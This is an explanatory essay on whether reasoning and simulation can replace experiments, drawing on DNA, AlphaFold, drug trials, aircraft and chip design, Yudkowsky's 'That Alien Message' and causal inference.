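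Reasoning supplied the arrangement that fit all these facts. The arrangement also suggested how genes copy themselves, since each chain can serve as a template for the other. Franklin and her colleague Maurice Wilkins then helped validate the model. In the University of Manchester's *Rosalind Franklin's contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted* (2023), the historians Matthew Cobb and Nathaniel Comfort describe Franklin as an equal member of a group of four who solved the structure.

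A few weeks earlier Linus Pauling, probably the best structural chemist in the world, had published a model of DNA with three chains and the backbones packed together in the middle. His calculations took less than a week to reach the basic design (Hager 1995, *The Triple Helix*). Pauling had only old X-ray pictures, blurred because they showed a mixture of DNA's wet and dry forms. He had heard about Chargaff's ratios in 1947 and ignored them. He never got the atoms in the middle of his model to fit properly.

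The model also contained a basic chemical mistake. It relied on hydrogen atoms to hold the three chains together, but DNA loses those atoms under normal conditions. Without them, the backbones are negatively charged and would repel each other. Watson and Crick confirmed this in a textbook Pauling had written.

Pauling had some reason to trust his judgement. Two years earlier he had published the alpha helix, a common structure in proteins, even though one feature in the X-ray data seemed to contradict it. He was right, and the feature later turned out not to matter. But that model rested on more than a decade of work and very exact measurements of the parts, and he had almost no comparable groundwork for DNA. His earlier success made a weak case for his DNA model look stronger, as Le Verrier's had for Vulcan.

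A careful reasoner with a library could have rejected the triple-helix model of DNA, but would also have wanted Franklin's measurements to find the double helix, and she had not yet published many of them.

### Accidents that evolution kept

Chemistry allows only a few ways to build a long, regular molecule out of DNA's parts, so a good modeller with good data could find the right one. But an enormous number of genetic codes are chemically possible. *The Origin of the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1968) compares two explanations for why living things share the code they have.

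In the first theory, each amino acid has a chemical affinity for its own triplets, so phenylalanine had to be encoded by UUU or something very like it. If so, a good enough chemist could in principle calculate the code. Crick thought such an affinity unlikely for most amino acids. One piece of evidence was that a bacterial transfer RNA still picked up its amino acid, tyrosine, after a mutation had changed the three letters with which it recognises its triplet.

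Crick called the second explanation the frozen accident. The first assignments were partly due to chance, and evolution could adjust them while organisms had only a few crude proteins. Once organisms depended on many finely adjusted proteins, a change to the code would have altered nearly all of them at once and killed the organism. All later life inherited the code of a single ancestral population.

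Biologists have since found organisms with slightly different codes. Even in human cells, the mitochondria, which have their own DNA, read UGA as the amino acid tryptophan, while the rest of the cell reads it as a stop signal. *What Froze the Genetic Code?* (Ribas de Pouplana, Torres and Rafels-Ybern, 2017) concludes that the code is nevertheless mostly fixed, and *Frozen Accident Pushing 50* (2017) also reports that most of the assignments are universal. The exceptions show that a working cell can use a different code.

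The genetic code is not completely arbitrary. Crick noticed that every triplet with U in the middle stands for an amino acid that avoids water, so a mistake in one of the other letters often does little harm. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst calculated that only about one in a million random codes would limit the damage from errors better than the real one. A theorist could therefore have predicted that similar amino acids would tend to have similar triplets. But a huge number of codes have that property, and no principle determines which of them we use.

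Another reason predictions in biology so often fail, according to Fry, is that theorists don't know all the parts. For most of the 1950s they thought the RNA in ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, carried the instructions from the genes. Nobody had thought of messenger RNA, the separate, short-lived copy that does carry them. A biologist trying to predict how a cell makes antibodies lacked the nearly complete list of relevant factors that a physicist had when predicting the orbit of Mercury in 1915.

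However, biologists only need to discover an accident once. They worked out the genetic code mainly in one species of bacterium, and the same code, with small changes, applies to tobacco plants and people. Once they had published it, anyone could use it.

### AlphaFold and the data behind it

The largest use of recorded accidents so far is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, which determines what it can do. Biologists had known since the 1960s that the sequence of amino acids is often enough to determine the shape, but they could rarely calculate the shape from the sequence. Finding a shape by experiment could take months or years.

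In 2020 AlphaFold entered a contest in which researchers predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. Determining a structure costs about $100,000 by a common estimate, so repeating the work would cost roughly $17 billion. The program also draws on observations of what evolution has produced, by comparing each protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one requires a matching change in the other.

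Researchers can also predict protein shapes by relying much more on physics. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues simulated the folding of 12 small proteins on a computer built for the purpose, and mostly got the right shapes. The simulations took an enormous amount of computing, even though the proteins were unusually short and fast to fold. Recorded data made it much easier to predict protein shapes in general.

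By 2022 Google DeepMind had published the shapes its AlphaFold program predicted for over 200 million proteins. For many biologists these predictions have replaced the first round of laboratory work on a protein's shape, but not the later rounds. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray measurements and found that even those rated very high-confidence were sometimes wrong, in the overall arrangement and in local details. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. The original program also gives only one shape for a protein that may need to move to work, and it predicts the effects of single mutations poorly.

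More computing does not necessarily make up for missing data. Stanford HAI reports that a protein model with 111 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) beat the previous leaders on a standard test of predicting the effects of mutations. In genomics, a model with 200 million parameters outperformed one with 40 billion.

### Designing new proteins

Researchers can also run this kind of program in reverse to design a protein with a chosen shape or function. The usual test is whether the new protein binds to a target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. Until recently, laboratories often had to screen thousands of designs to find one that bound.

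Success rates are now much higher. BindCraft, a method that Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, produced small binding proteins for 12 targets. Between 10% and 100% of the tested designs worked, depending on the target. Antibodies are harder to design because they bind with flexible loops whose shape is difficult to predict. In June 2025 the company Chai Discovery tested up to 20 antibody designs from its Chai-2 model against each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs bound, and half of the targets had at least one design that bound. In November 2025 the company Nabla Bio reported binders for all 16 targets it tried, with success rates of 39% for small single-part antibodies and 18% for full-sized ones.

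Going by Chai-2's results, a system with no laboratory could propose 20 antibodies for a new target, with about an even chance that at least one would bind. Finding out which, if any, bind would take a fairly small experiment, compared with the 20,000 tests that went into the ammonia catalyst. Binding is only the first requirement for a medicine. An antibody may also bind to other things, clump together in storage or provoke an immune reaction, and blocking its target may not help the patient.

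### Predicting what a cell will do

Predicting how a whole cell will respond to a change is much harder than predicting a protein's shape. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and many of them affect each other. In 2025 several groups released "virtual cell" models, which are meant to predict the effects of switching off a gene or adding a drug.

The early results were disappointing. In August 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders published a comparison of seven deep-learning models with some deliberately simple methods. One task was to predict the effect of activating two genes at once. None of the seven models did better than adding the known effects of activating each gene separately, which ignores any interaction between them. For genes whose alteration was not in their training data, the models did not consistently beat a prediction based on the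 average effect of the other alterations.

The Arc Institute in California had released a model called State a couple of months earlier, trained on data from more than 100 million experimentally altered cells. State did beat simple methods on several large data sets, which suggests that part of the problem was a shortage of the right data. Stanford HAI judged in 2026 that virtual cell models still need experimental validation.

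Stanford HAI also notes that biologists have abundant DNA sequences, with one collection containing 9.3 trillion letters, but far fewer measurements of what happens when somebody deliberately changes a cell. These models need such measurements, which come from experiments rather than observation, so a system that could only read would not have enough of them. It might get further by combining old experiments more cleverly, but many combinations of genes, drugs and cell types have never been tried.

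### Medicines in people

A new drug usually goes through three phases of clinical trials. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, and two partners followed 9,704 drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and calculated how many advanced from each stage.

| Stage | Main question | Moved on | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe enough to continue? | 52% | 48% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 29% | 71% |
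| Phase III | Does it work in a large trial? | 58% | 42% |
| Regulator's review | Should doctors be able to prescribe it? | 91% | 9% |

Multiplying the four success rates gives 7.9%, so about 12 out of 13 drugs that entered trials did not reach the market. Companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons, but lack of benefit and harmful side effects account for most failures. These drugs had already worked in cells and usually in animals. If animal experiments so often fail to predict a drug's effects in people, a calculation based on those experiments will probably fail too.

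AI has improved some stages more than others. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results for molecules that AI had helped to discover. In phase I, 21 out of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase II, four out of 10 had succeeded, but 10 molecules are too few to distinguish this from the usual rate with any confidence. If AI raised phase I success to 88% and changed nothing else, the share of drugs reaching the market would rise from 7.9% to about 13%, which would be very valuable, though most drugs would still fail.

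Some people expect the larger gains to come from doing many more experiments. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, writes that a new generation of drugs came from brute-force analysis of huge data sets instead of elegant hypotheses, and expects robots to carry out trial and error on an industrial scale. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, is more doubtful about the pace, because mice take months to breed and volunteers take years to recruit. He describes Capable, a company that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, it built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept vets on standby.

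The results for individual drugs are mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In 2025 it published the results of a phase II trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo had lost 20. This is encouraging, but the highest-dose group had only 18 patients. In the same year Recursion dropped REC-994, an existing compound that its AI had picked for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, after early signs of benefit faded with longer treatment.

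By the end of 2025, zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had got further than either. Its designers relied heavily on physical simulation as well as machine learning, and in December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had succeeded in two phase III trials. The biology was less uncertain in this case because another company's drug that blocks the same protein, TYK2, had been on the market since 2022. The simulations helped chemists find a better molecule, but doctors already had evidence from patients that the target was right.

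## Can engineers design something new that works the first time?

Engineers seldom build something really new that works as designed the first time, even though they have an advantage over biologists. They choose the parts of a machine themselves, so they have a complete list of them. They also know most of the relevant laws. The equations for the flow of air, for example, date from the nineteenth century.

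A new design may fail the first time partly because materials vary. Two steel bars from the same mill differ slightly in strength, and either may contain a tiny crack. An engineer calculates with the strength on the data sheet, but a bar that breaks is probably one with a crack.

Engineers also don't know exactly what conditions a new design will face. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 65 kilometres per hour. Its designers had allowed for much stronger winds, but only as a steady sideways push. They had not considered that wind could make such a light, shallow deck twist back and forth until it broke.

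Finally, parts affect each other. A machine with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. Suppose each pair has one chance in 1,000 of interacting badly in a way nobody foresaw. The small machine has a 96% chance of no such interactions (0.999⁴⁵), and the large one has a 0.7% chance. This exaggerates the problem, because most parts of a real machine have little to do with each other, but reliable parts don't guarantee a reliable machine. Kraft, in *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?*, reports that the major defects engineers find late in developing an aircraft usually arise where its main systems meet. Flight tests of a new military aircraft reveal ten structural flaws on average, even after extensive simulation and ground testing, and fixing one can cost up to $1 billion.

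### The Wright brothers' missing lift

In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a glider that produced only a third of the lift they had calculated, according to NASA. They had used the standard formula:

L = k × V² × S × C

L is the lift, V is the speed of the air and S is the area of the wing. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and the brothers took it from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal. The number k describes how hard moving air presses on a flat plate. Engineers called it Smeaton's coefficient and usually gave it as 0.005, in pounds, feet and miles per hour. The brothers estimated it at about 0.0033 from their own kites and gliders.

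That correction lowers the predicted lift by a third, but the glider's lift was two-thirds below the prediction, so something else was also wrong. The brothers suspected Lilienthal's tables. In the autumn of 1901 they built a small wind tunnel and tested model wings in it. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission counts 38 models, each tested at 45 angles, or about 1,700 measurements, while Centennial of Flight's *The impact of the tunnel* gives more than 200 wing surfaces. The brothers were surprised to find that the tables were largely correct. But Lilienthal had measured wings with different proportions from theirs, which probably explains much of the remaining error.

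A careful reader could have found part of the problem without a wind tunnel, because other researchers, including the American scientist Samuel Langley, had already published lower values for k. But nobody had published the lift of the wings the Wrights wanted to build. They designed their 1902 glider from their own measurements, and it flew much as they had calculated. Their powered aeroplane followed in December 1903.

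### Testing without an adequate theory

The American engineer and historian Walter Vincenti called this kind of work parameter variation in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. Engineers systematically change the features of a device, or the conditions it works in, and measure its performance each time. This gives them the design data they need even when no theory can supply it.

Vincenti's main example was a series of propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley began at Stanford University during the First World War. A theory of propellers already existed, which treated each slice of a blade as a small wing, but engineers could not rely on it to choose a design. Durand and Lesley made 48 model propellers and tested them in a wind tunnel. Covering three values of one feature and two values of each of four others takes exactly that many:

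3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48

Reasoning saved them from having to test every size and speed as well. For propellers of the same shape, efficiency depends mainly on one ratio:

J = V / (n × D)

where V is the forward speed, n is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter. A small model can therefore stand in for a large propeller with the same J. This is only approximately true, so they also had to check it. Durand and Lesley compared their models with theory in *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory* and with full-size propellers in flight in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (1926).

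Once Durand and Lesley's measurements were published, other people could reason from them. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* shows that plotting the speed of the air behind the propeller against the speed of the blade tips gives a straight line over the range that matters for flight. A reasoning system could find patterns like this in old data, but it would have less reason to trust the line for a blade unlike any that Durand and Lesley had tested.

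### Fewer wings, but not fewer hours

Aircraft designers can now simulate the flow of air around a wing by dividing the space into small cells. In 2006 a Boeing director told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had tested 77 wings in wind tunnels to design the 767 in 1980, but only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later (Garrett, *Testimony of Michael Garrett*). The measurements on those 11 matched the simulations. Boeing (2003) had earlier put the figure for the 767 at "more than 50", but even a drop from 50 to 11 is large. Simulation wasn't the only reason for the drop, because Boeing had also learned from the aircraft in between. Ball (2008), in *Contributions of CFD to the 787*, lists those lessons alongside simulation and an extensive programme of wind-tunnel tests.

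The time that aircraft spend in wind tunnels has not fallen in the same way. Kraft wrote in 2010 that developing an aircraft took as many wind-tunnel hours as it had 20 years earlier, although the tunnels had become at least four times as efficient. Steinle, Mickle and Mills estimate in *A 2025+ View of the Art of Wind Tunnel Testing* that a modern airliner takes 15,000 to 20,000 hours. The three versions of the F-35 fighter took 63,000 hours, enough to keep one tunnel running day and night for about seven years.

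These figures are compatible, because designers use simulation to reject bad wings and then measure the good ones in more detail. The computers that help fly a modern military aircraft need accurate data on how it responds at every speed and angle. Both sides also had something to promote. Boeing's director was praising supercomputers, while Kraft, Steinle and Steinle's colleagues all worked at or for a wind-tunnel centre. Computers have become much faster since 2010, so the balance has probably moved further towards simulation.

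Progress is slow because finer simulations need so much more computation. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional grid requires eight times as many cells and time steps half as long, so the work grows 16-fold. Making the cells ten times narrower takes 10,000 times as much work. Turbulent air contains eddies far too small for such a grid, so engineers approximate their effects, much as chemists approximate the behaviour of electrons. These approximations work well when air flows smoothly over a wing, but less well when the air breaks away from the surface, as it does near a stall. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility describes a Boeing simulation that produced three different solutions for the same wing in the same flight conditions, leaving the engineers to work out which one was right.

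A simulation of airflow also leaves out most of what can go wrong with an aircraft. In 2009, a test that bent the 787's wings on the ground damaged the structure where they join the body, and Boeing had to delay the first flight by almost six months. In January 2013, regulators grounded the 787 after batteries failed on two aircraft within two weeks. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours by then.

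Kraft also worries about what engineers lose when they do fewer experiments. He describes an MIT study that compared aircraft programmes over four decades. Designers in the 1970s kept their aircraft closer to the planned weight than designers in the 1990s, who had better software but less experience. The later aircraft were also more complicated, so this is weak evidence against the software, but it suggests that simulation did not fully replace tacit knowledge.

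Before an aircraft can carry passengers, its maker has to show regulators that it is safe. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*, describe this process as still "fundamentally built upon physical testing". They include engineers from Boeing, Airbus and NASA, who would like to do less physical testing. Regulators already accept calculations for some small changes, such as adding an antenna cover to an approved aircraft. Aerospace America reports that for many other requirements, the predictions are not accurate enough and nobody knows how large the errors are. On 31 July 2026 NASA opened its first major new wind tunnel in more than 40 years.

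### Why so few chips work at first

Digital chips ought to be easier to get right the first time, because their transistors act as switches that are either on or off, so a computer can reproduce a chip's logic exactly. Making the first batch of an advanced chip costs millions of dollars, which gives designers a strong reason to simulate it thoroughly beforehand. They also have some of the best design software in engineering.

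In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents working on chips reported "first-silicon success", meaning the first version they manufactured was good enough to put into production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. In earlier surveys it stayed between 30% and 33% for years, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Siemens sells software for checking chips, so it benefits if customers think checking is getting harder. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports 320 respondents working on chips, so 5% is about 16 people. In 2024 the organisers changed how they recruited participants, which makes the older figures hard to compare with newer ones. Many of the respondents also work on processors and AI chips, which are among the most complicated chips. A chip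 that needs a second version may also mostly work, but have one faulty function or use too much power.

Even so, most teams apparently cannot get a new chip entirely right on a computer. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that the hardest failures increasingly occur where separately checked parts meet. Even if each block of a chip is correct, the finished product can fail when the blocks, the software and the power supply interact under real conditions.

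The success rate has fallen even though design software has improved, because engineers use better tools to attempt harder designs. Kraft makes the same point about aircraft. A team using today's software to design a chip from 2010 would probably succeed much more than 5% of the time.

### Simulation after the end of nuclear tests

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. For the next three decades it maintained its weapons without exploding any of them. Scientists at the government's laboratories simulated the weapons on some of the world's fastest computers and checked the simulations against the records of old tests. They also took weapons apart to see how they were ageing, and ran experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Each year the heads of the laboratories judged whether the weapons would still work, and they did not conclude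 that they needed a nuclear test to be sure.

Simulation could replace these tests because the question was narrow. The designs had already worked, and scientists needed to know whether age or small repairs had changed them enough to matter. They also knew from the old tests where their programs were accurate. Someone with the same computers but no data from such tests would have much less reason to trust the simulations.

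One of the same laboratories had more trouble with a new kind of experiment. At the National Ignition Facility in California, physicists use lasers to make a small capsule of hydrogen fuse. Guided by simulations, they hoped that by 2012 the fuel would release more energy than the lasers delivered, but they did not succeed until December 2022. They understood the general physics very well, but no earlier laser experiment had reached those conditions, so they had little data for calibrating the simulations.

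### Software is the exception

A programmer can test a program on the same kind of machine that will run it, so the test uses the real thing instead of a model. Running the test a million times costs almost nothing. Every copy of the program is identical, so one copy can't have a hidden flaw that the others lack, the way one steel bar can have a hidden crack.

Sometimes programmers can go further and prove that a program will behave correctly for every possible input. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. There is good evidence that such proofs help. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah used random programs to test compilers, which translate code into instructions for a processor. They found errors in every compiler they tested. One of these, CompCert, had a proof that most of its translation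 was correct, and the errors they found in it were all in parts the proof did not cover.

A proof still depends on assumptions about the specification and the hardware. In 2018 researchers revealed that many common processors could leak secret data through small differences in timing, even when the software had no mistakes. Programmers also lose some of their advantage when the machine does not exist yet. They can run software for a new chip on an emulator, a machine that imitates the chip, but *Five Signals* (2026) warns that the finished product can fail even if the software starts up properly on the emulator. For ordinary software on ordinary computers, though, a reasoning system that can run programs can validate its own work.

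### When an untested design can succeed

Engineers sometimes get a physical machine right without testing it as a whole. In 2012 NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars by lowering it on cables from a hovering, rocket-powered platform. Engineers could not rehearse the full landing on Earth, where the gravity and air are different, but it worked the first time. They had tested the parachute, engines and radar separately, and earlier missions had measured the Martian atmosphere. So a design can work the first time if engineers know its parts well and can predict how they will interact.

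Engineers don't usually build a full-size prototype of a bridge. They use familiar materials and shapes, and they make the structure considerably stronger than their calculations require. The extra strength covers weak steel, heavy lorries and small mistakes in the calculations. It did not save the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, whose deck was far more slender than those of earlier suspension bridges. Its extra strength against a steady wind was little help against twisting.

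Safety margins make a machine heavier, slower or more expensive, so companies in competitive industries keep them small. An airline will not buy an aircraft that burns 10% more fuel just so that its designers can avoid wind-tunnel tests. Airliners and advanced chips therefore probably need more testing than something that merely has to work. A reasoning system with no laboratory could choose a simple, oversized design close to ones that engineers have already tested, and accept worse performance. It would have more trouble with a machine that only works if everything is nearly perfect, or one that uses a material whose properties nobody has measured.

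## How much can be worked out from a few observations?

An engineer who doesn't know the strength of a new material usually has to order a test. Some people argue that a much cleverer reasoner could skip the test by learning far more than people do from existing measurements. The best-known argument for this idea is *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI.

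The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people as clever as Einstein are common. One day the stars begin to flicker, one per second. After a month and a half the flickers amount to 4,194,304 bits. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, here whether a star got brighter or dimmer.) People notice that the bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells and neighbouring cells are similar. After years of work they have two main theories, one being that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show bright students the first 32 rows and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory, and by the fourth grid there is little left to learn about how the objects move.

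These people turn out to live in a simulation whose slow-witted builders are trying to teach them to talk. The people stand for an AI, and the builders for us. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

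### Counting bits

The strongest part of the argument is arithmetic. In a guessing game, a well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number of possible answers. Picking one hypothesis out of N equally likely ones therefore takes about

log₂(N)

bits. A million hypotheses need about 20 bits, and a trillion need only about 40. A modest webcam frame has 640 × 480 pixels with 24 bits of colour each, or about 7.4 million bits. Someone who looks at the frame and sees an apple has used very few of them.

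The reasoner doesn't have to be efficient. If each bit eliminated a quarter of the remaining hypotheses instead of half, narrowing a trillion hypotheses to one would take about 96 bits, which is still a tiny fraction of the data in one frame.

Yudkowsky had applied the same arithmetic to Einstein in an earlier essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*. A person needs about 27 bits of evidence just to single out the right theory from 100 million for attention. Since Einstein did pick out the right equations, Yudkowsky argues, he must already have had enough evidence for them, and probably much more, which entitled him to be confident before anyone photographed the 1919 eclipse. Readers objected that Einstein may have been lucky, since many theorists are sure of their theories and we remember the ones who turned out to be right. That is a good objection to the point about confidence, especially since Einstein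 had spent two years defending the *Entwurf* theory. But a reasoner who wants to find right theories reliably, rather than by luck, still needs that much evidence.

Real hypotheses are not equally likely, so the argument also needs a rule for ranking them. Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule from the 1960s. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs data. A program L bits long starts with a weight of

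2⁻ᴸ

so each additional bit halves its weight. The reasoner throws out every program whose output conflicts with the observations and uses the rest to make predictions. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer. Yudkowsky offers it as an upper limit, and he is right that human scientists are nowhere near it.

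### What three frames contain

Yudkowsky accepts that a bit of data is not always a bit of evidence. He notes that a repetitive message contains no more information than a compressed copy of it, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued in 2023 that these two exceptions refute the claim about the apple.

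Most of the 7.4 million bits repeat each other, because a red pixel on an apple usually has red neighbours. In titotal's example, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on is hardly more informative than a toy camera. Successive frames are repetitive too. For the apple's fall, three frames mainly give its height at three moments. Constant acceleration has three adjustable numbers (the starting height, the starting speed and the acceleration), so it can fit any three heights exactly. Testing it requires at least four frames, and by the two-thousandth, further frames add almost nothing about the fall.

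The effects that would reveal a law of gravity are also far too small to see. Take two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives the force between them as

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

and dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (The figure in titotal's post is about ten times too small, apparently because it leaves out the division.) In empty space, with nothing else pulling on them, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in the first ten seconds, roughly the width of a dozen atoms, and they would collide after about 30 hours. The post gives one atom's width and five days.

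The correction does not make the attraction easier to detect with a webcam. At 30 frames a second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, during which each apple would move towards the other by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. If a pixel covers a millimetre, the camera would have to detect a movement about 17 billion times smaller than a pixel. A gentle breeze also pushes on an apple about seven billion times as hard as the other apple pulls. More video might not help, because air flowing around the two apples could consistently draw them together, as gravity would. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he used lead balls of about 160 kilograms and enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts.

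Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's would be even harder. At the Earth's surface, their predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, and an observer who doesn't know the Earth's mass could cancel even that difference by assuming a slightly different mass.

### Too many laws that fit

The apple's downward acceleration underdetermines its cause, and titotal lists several possibilities. The ground may exert a constant force on everything, objects may simply speed up unless something stops them, or the camera may be in a spaceship that is accelerating upwards. Newton's explanation requires the observer to suppose that there is an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away. Even then, three frames do not show that gravity weakens with distance, because its strength changes by only three parts in ten million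 between the bottom and top of a one-metre view.

A better camera or a trip up a mountain would rule out some of these rivals. The spaceship is harder to rule out because, by Einstein's principle of equivalence, the observer could not do so from inside a small closed room and would have to look over a wider area. A reasoner who took the spaceship seriously would be thinking along the same lines as Einstein, but Einstein also had special relativity and two centuries of astronomy.

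Counting bits does not reveal this problem, because the formula log₂(N) holds only if each bit can separate some hypotheses from others. If two laws predict the same frames, even a million frames leave their relative odds unchanged. Only a preference for short programs can separate them, and that preference favours a constant downward acceleration, which takes much less code than either theory of gravity.

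### The case for the superintelligence

Yudkowsky's defenders have some good answers. One is that general relativity may be simpler than it looks. Its main equation fits on one line, and readers have estimated that a program for it would take a few thousand bits if running time didn't matter. To a mind as familiar with curved geometry as we are with straight lines, Newton's theory might have no initial advantage. Another answer is that the inverse-square law isn't arbitrary. In three-dimensional space, the surface area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so an influence that spreads out evenly from a point weakens with the square of the distance.

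Other readers looked for clues in the light. Shadows show where the light is coming from, and drops of water on the apple bend it. If the reasoner could work out the laws of light, it could go on to Maxwell's equations and special relativity, a route closer to Einstein's own than one starting from the apple's fall. But it would need much more than a webcam, which records only three numbers per pixel. Each number adds up the light over a broad band of colour, which blurs out the narrow dark lines that show how atoms absorb light.

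The cleverest answer is that apples exist. In a world with only Newton's mechanics there would be no stable atoms, no chemistry and no fruit. A reasoner could therefore look for simple laws that eventually produce apples, and people to film them, and such laws might well include quantum mechanics and relativity. But to use this clue, it would have to calculate what each set of laws leads to. Brute force fails even for table salt, so it could hardly get from a candidate law to an orchard, and chemists designed their shortcuts for laws they already knew. (titotal had also played a trick on the readers. The apple and the grass in the post were computer graphics, and neither program contained a theory of gravity.)

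Much of the disagreement is about what "hypothesis" means. If Yudkowsky means only that general relativity would appear somewhere on the superintelligence's list, he may be right, because Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it. But there are up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ programs of 5,000 bits, so a list that long could include nearly anything. If he means that the frames would make the theory reasonably likely, as titotal takes him to, the claim is almost certainly wrong. titotal also asks whether the AI could use what it had learned to achieve anything.

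### When observation cannot show what causes what

More observations would eventually settle many questions, but even an unlimited number may not be enough to establish a cause. Suppose a survey finds that people who sleep badly are more often depressed. Poor sleep may cause depression, depression may cause poor sleep, or something else may cause both. All three explanations can produce the same figures, however many people answer the survey.

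The number of explanations grows very quickly with the number of variables. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, gives a mathematical example that works like a panel of lamps. Someone turns a master switch on or off at random, and ten red lamps follow it. There are also ten green lamps, each of which lights if the switch is on and every red lamp wired to it is lit. Anyone watching sees all the lamps on or all of them off. There are 10 × 10 = 100 possible wires between red and green lamps, each of which may be present or absent, so the number of possible wirings is

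2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

and all of them look identical. If every wiring is equally likely, an observer who watches for a billion years has no better chance of naming the right one than on the first day. An experimenter can find it by forcing one red lamp off and noting which green lamps stay dark when the switch is on. Ten experiments of this kind, one for each red lamp, reveal every wire.

The lamps are an extreme case because they always match. Emadi also proves that almost no information is missing if each variable has its own independent source of noise, every combination of values sometimes occurs, and the reasoner already knows which variables directly affect which others. In biology, researchers often don't know these direct effects and are trying to find them.

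Observation alone can sometimes show which way causation runs. A flat battery and an empty fuel tank both stop a car from starting. In a large set of records, flat batteries and empty tanks would be unrelated to each other but both related to failed starts. If no hidden factor is at work, the only explanation that fits is that both cause the failed starts. Enough observational data will also identify every causal link if every effect is proportional to its causes, there are no hidden common causes, and the random noise does not follow a bell curve.

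The reasoner still has to know that the world meets these conditions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that, outside a negligible set of cases, causal conclusions depend on assumptions that no statistical test can verify. Scientists get such assumptions from what they know about the subject, as John Snow did from what he knew about London's water supply. A reasoning system that has read widely can do the same, but it then relies on knowledge that people gathered, often by experiment.

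### How many experiments does it take?

If observation is not enough, a few experiments may be. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, a paper that dates from 2005, worked out how few will do. In their experiments, somebody sets one or more variables at random and observes the others. Their results assume that:

- the variables have no unmeasured common causes;
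- there is no feedback, in which A affects B and B affects A;
- the way researchers choose their samples does not distort the data;
- each experiment gives perfect information about which variables are statistically related, and these relations match the causal links, so that no two influences happen to cancel out.

When an experimenter sets a variable at random, the results show what it affects but not what normally affects it, because the random setting overrides its usual causes. If X is set at random and Y does not respond, then either Y causes X or there is no direct link between them. Telling these apart takes a second experiment, in which the experimenter either sets Y instead or leaves both alone. In the worst case, where every pair of variables is linked, the number of experiments needed for N variables is as follows.

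| Variables set at random in each experiment | Experiments needed | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One | N − 1 | 99 |
| At most k, where k is less than N/2 | (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k) | about 26, if k = 10 |
| Any number | log₂(N) rounded down, plus 1 | 7 |

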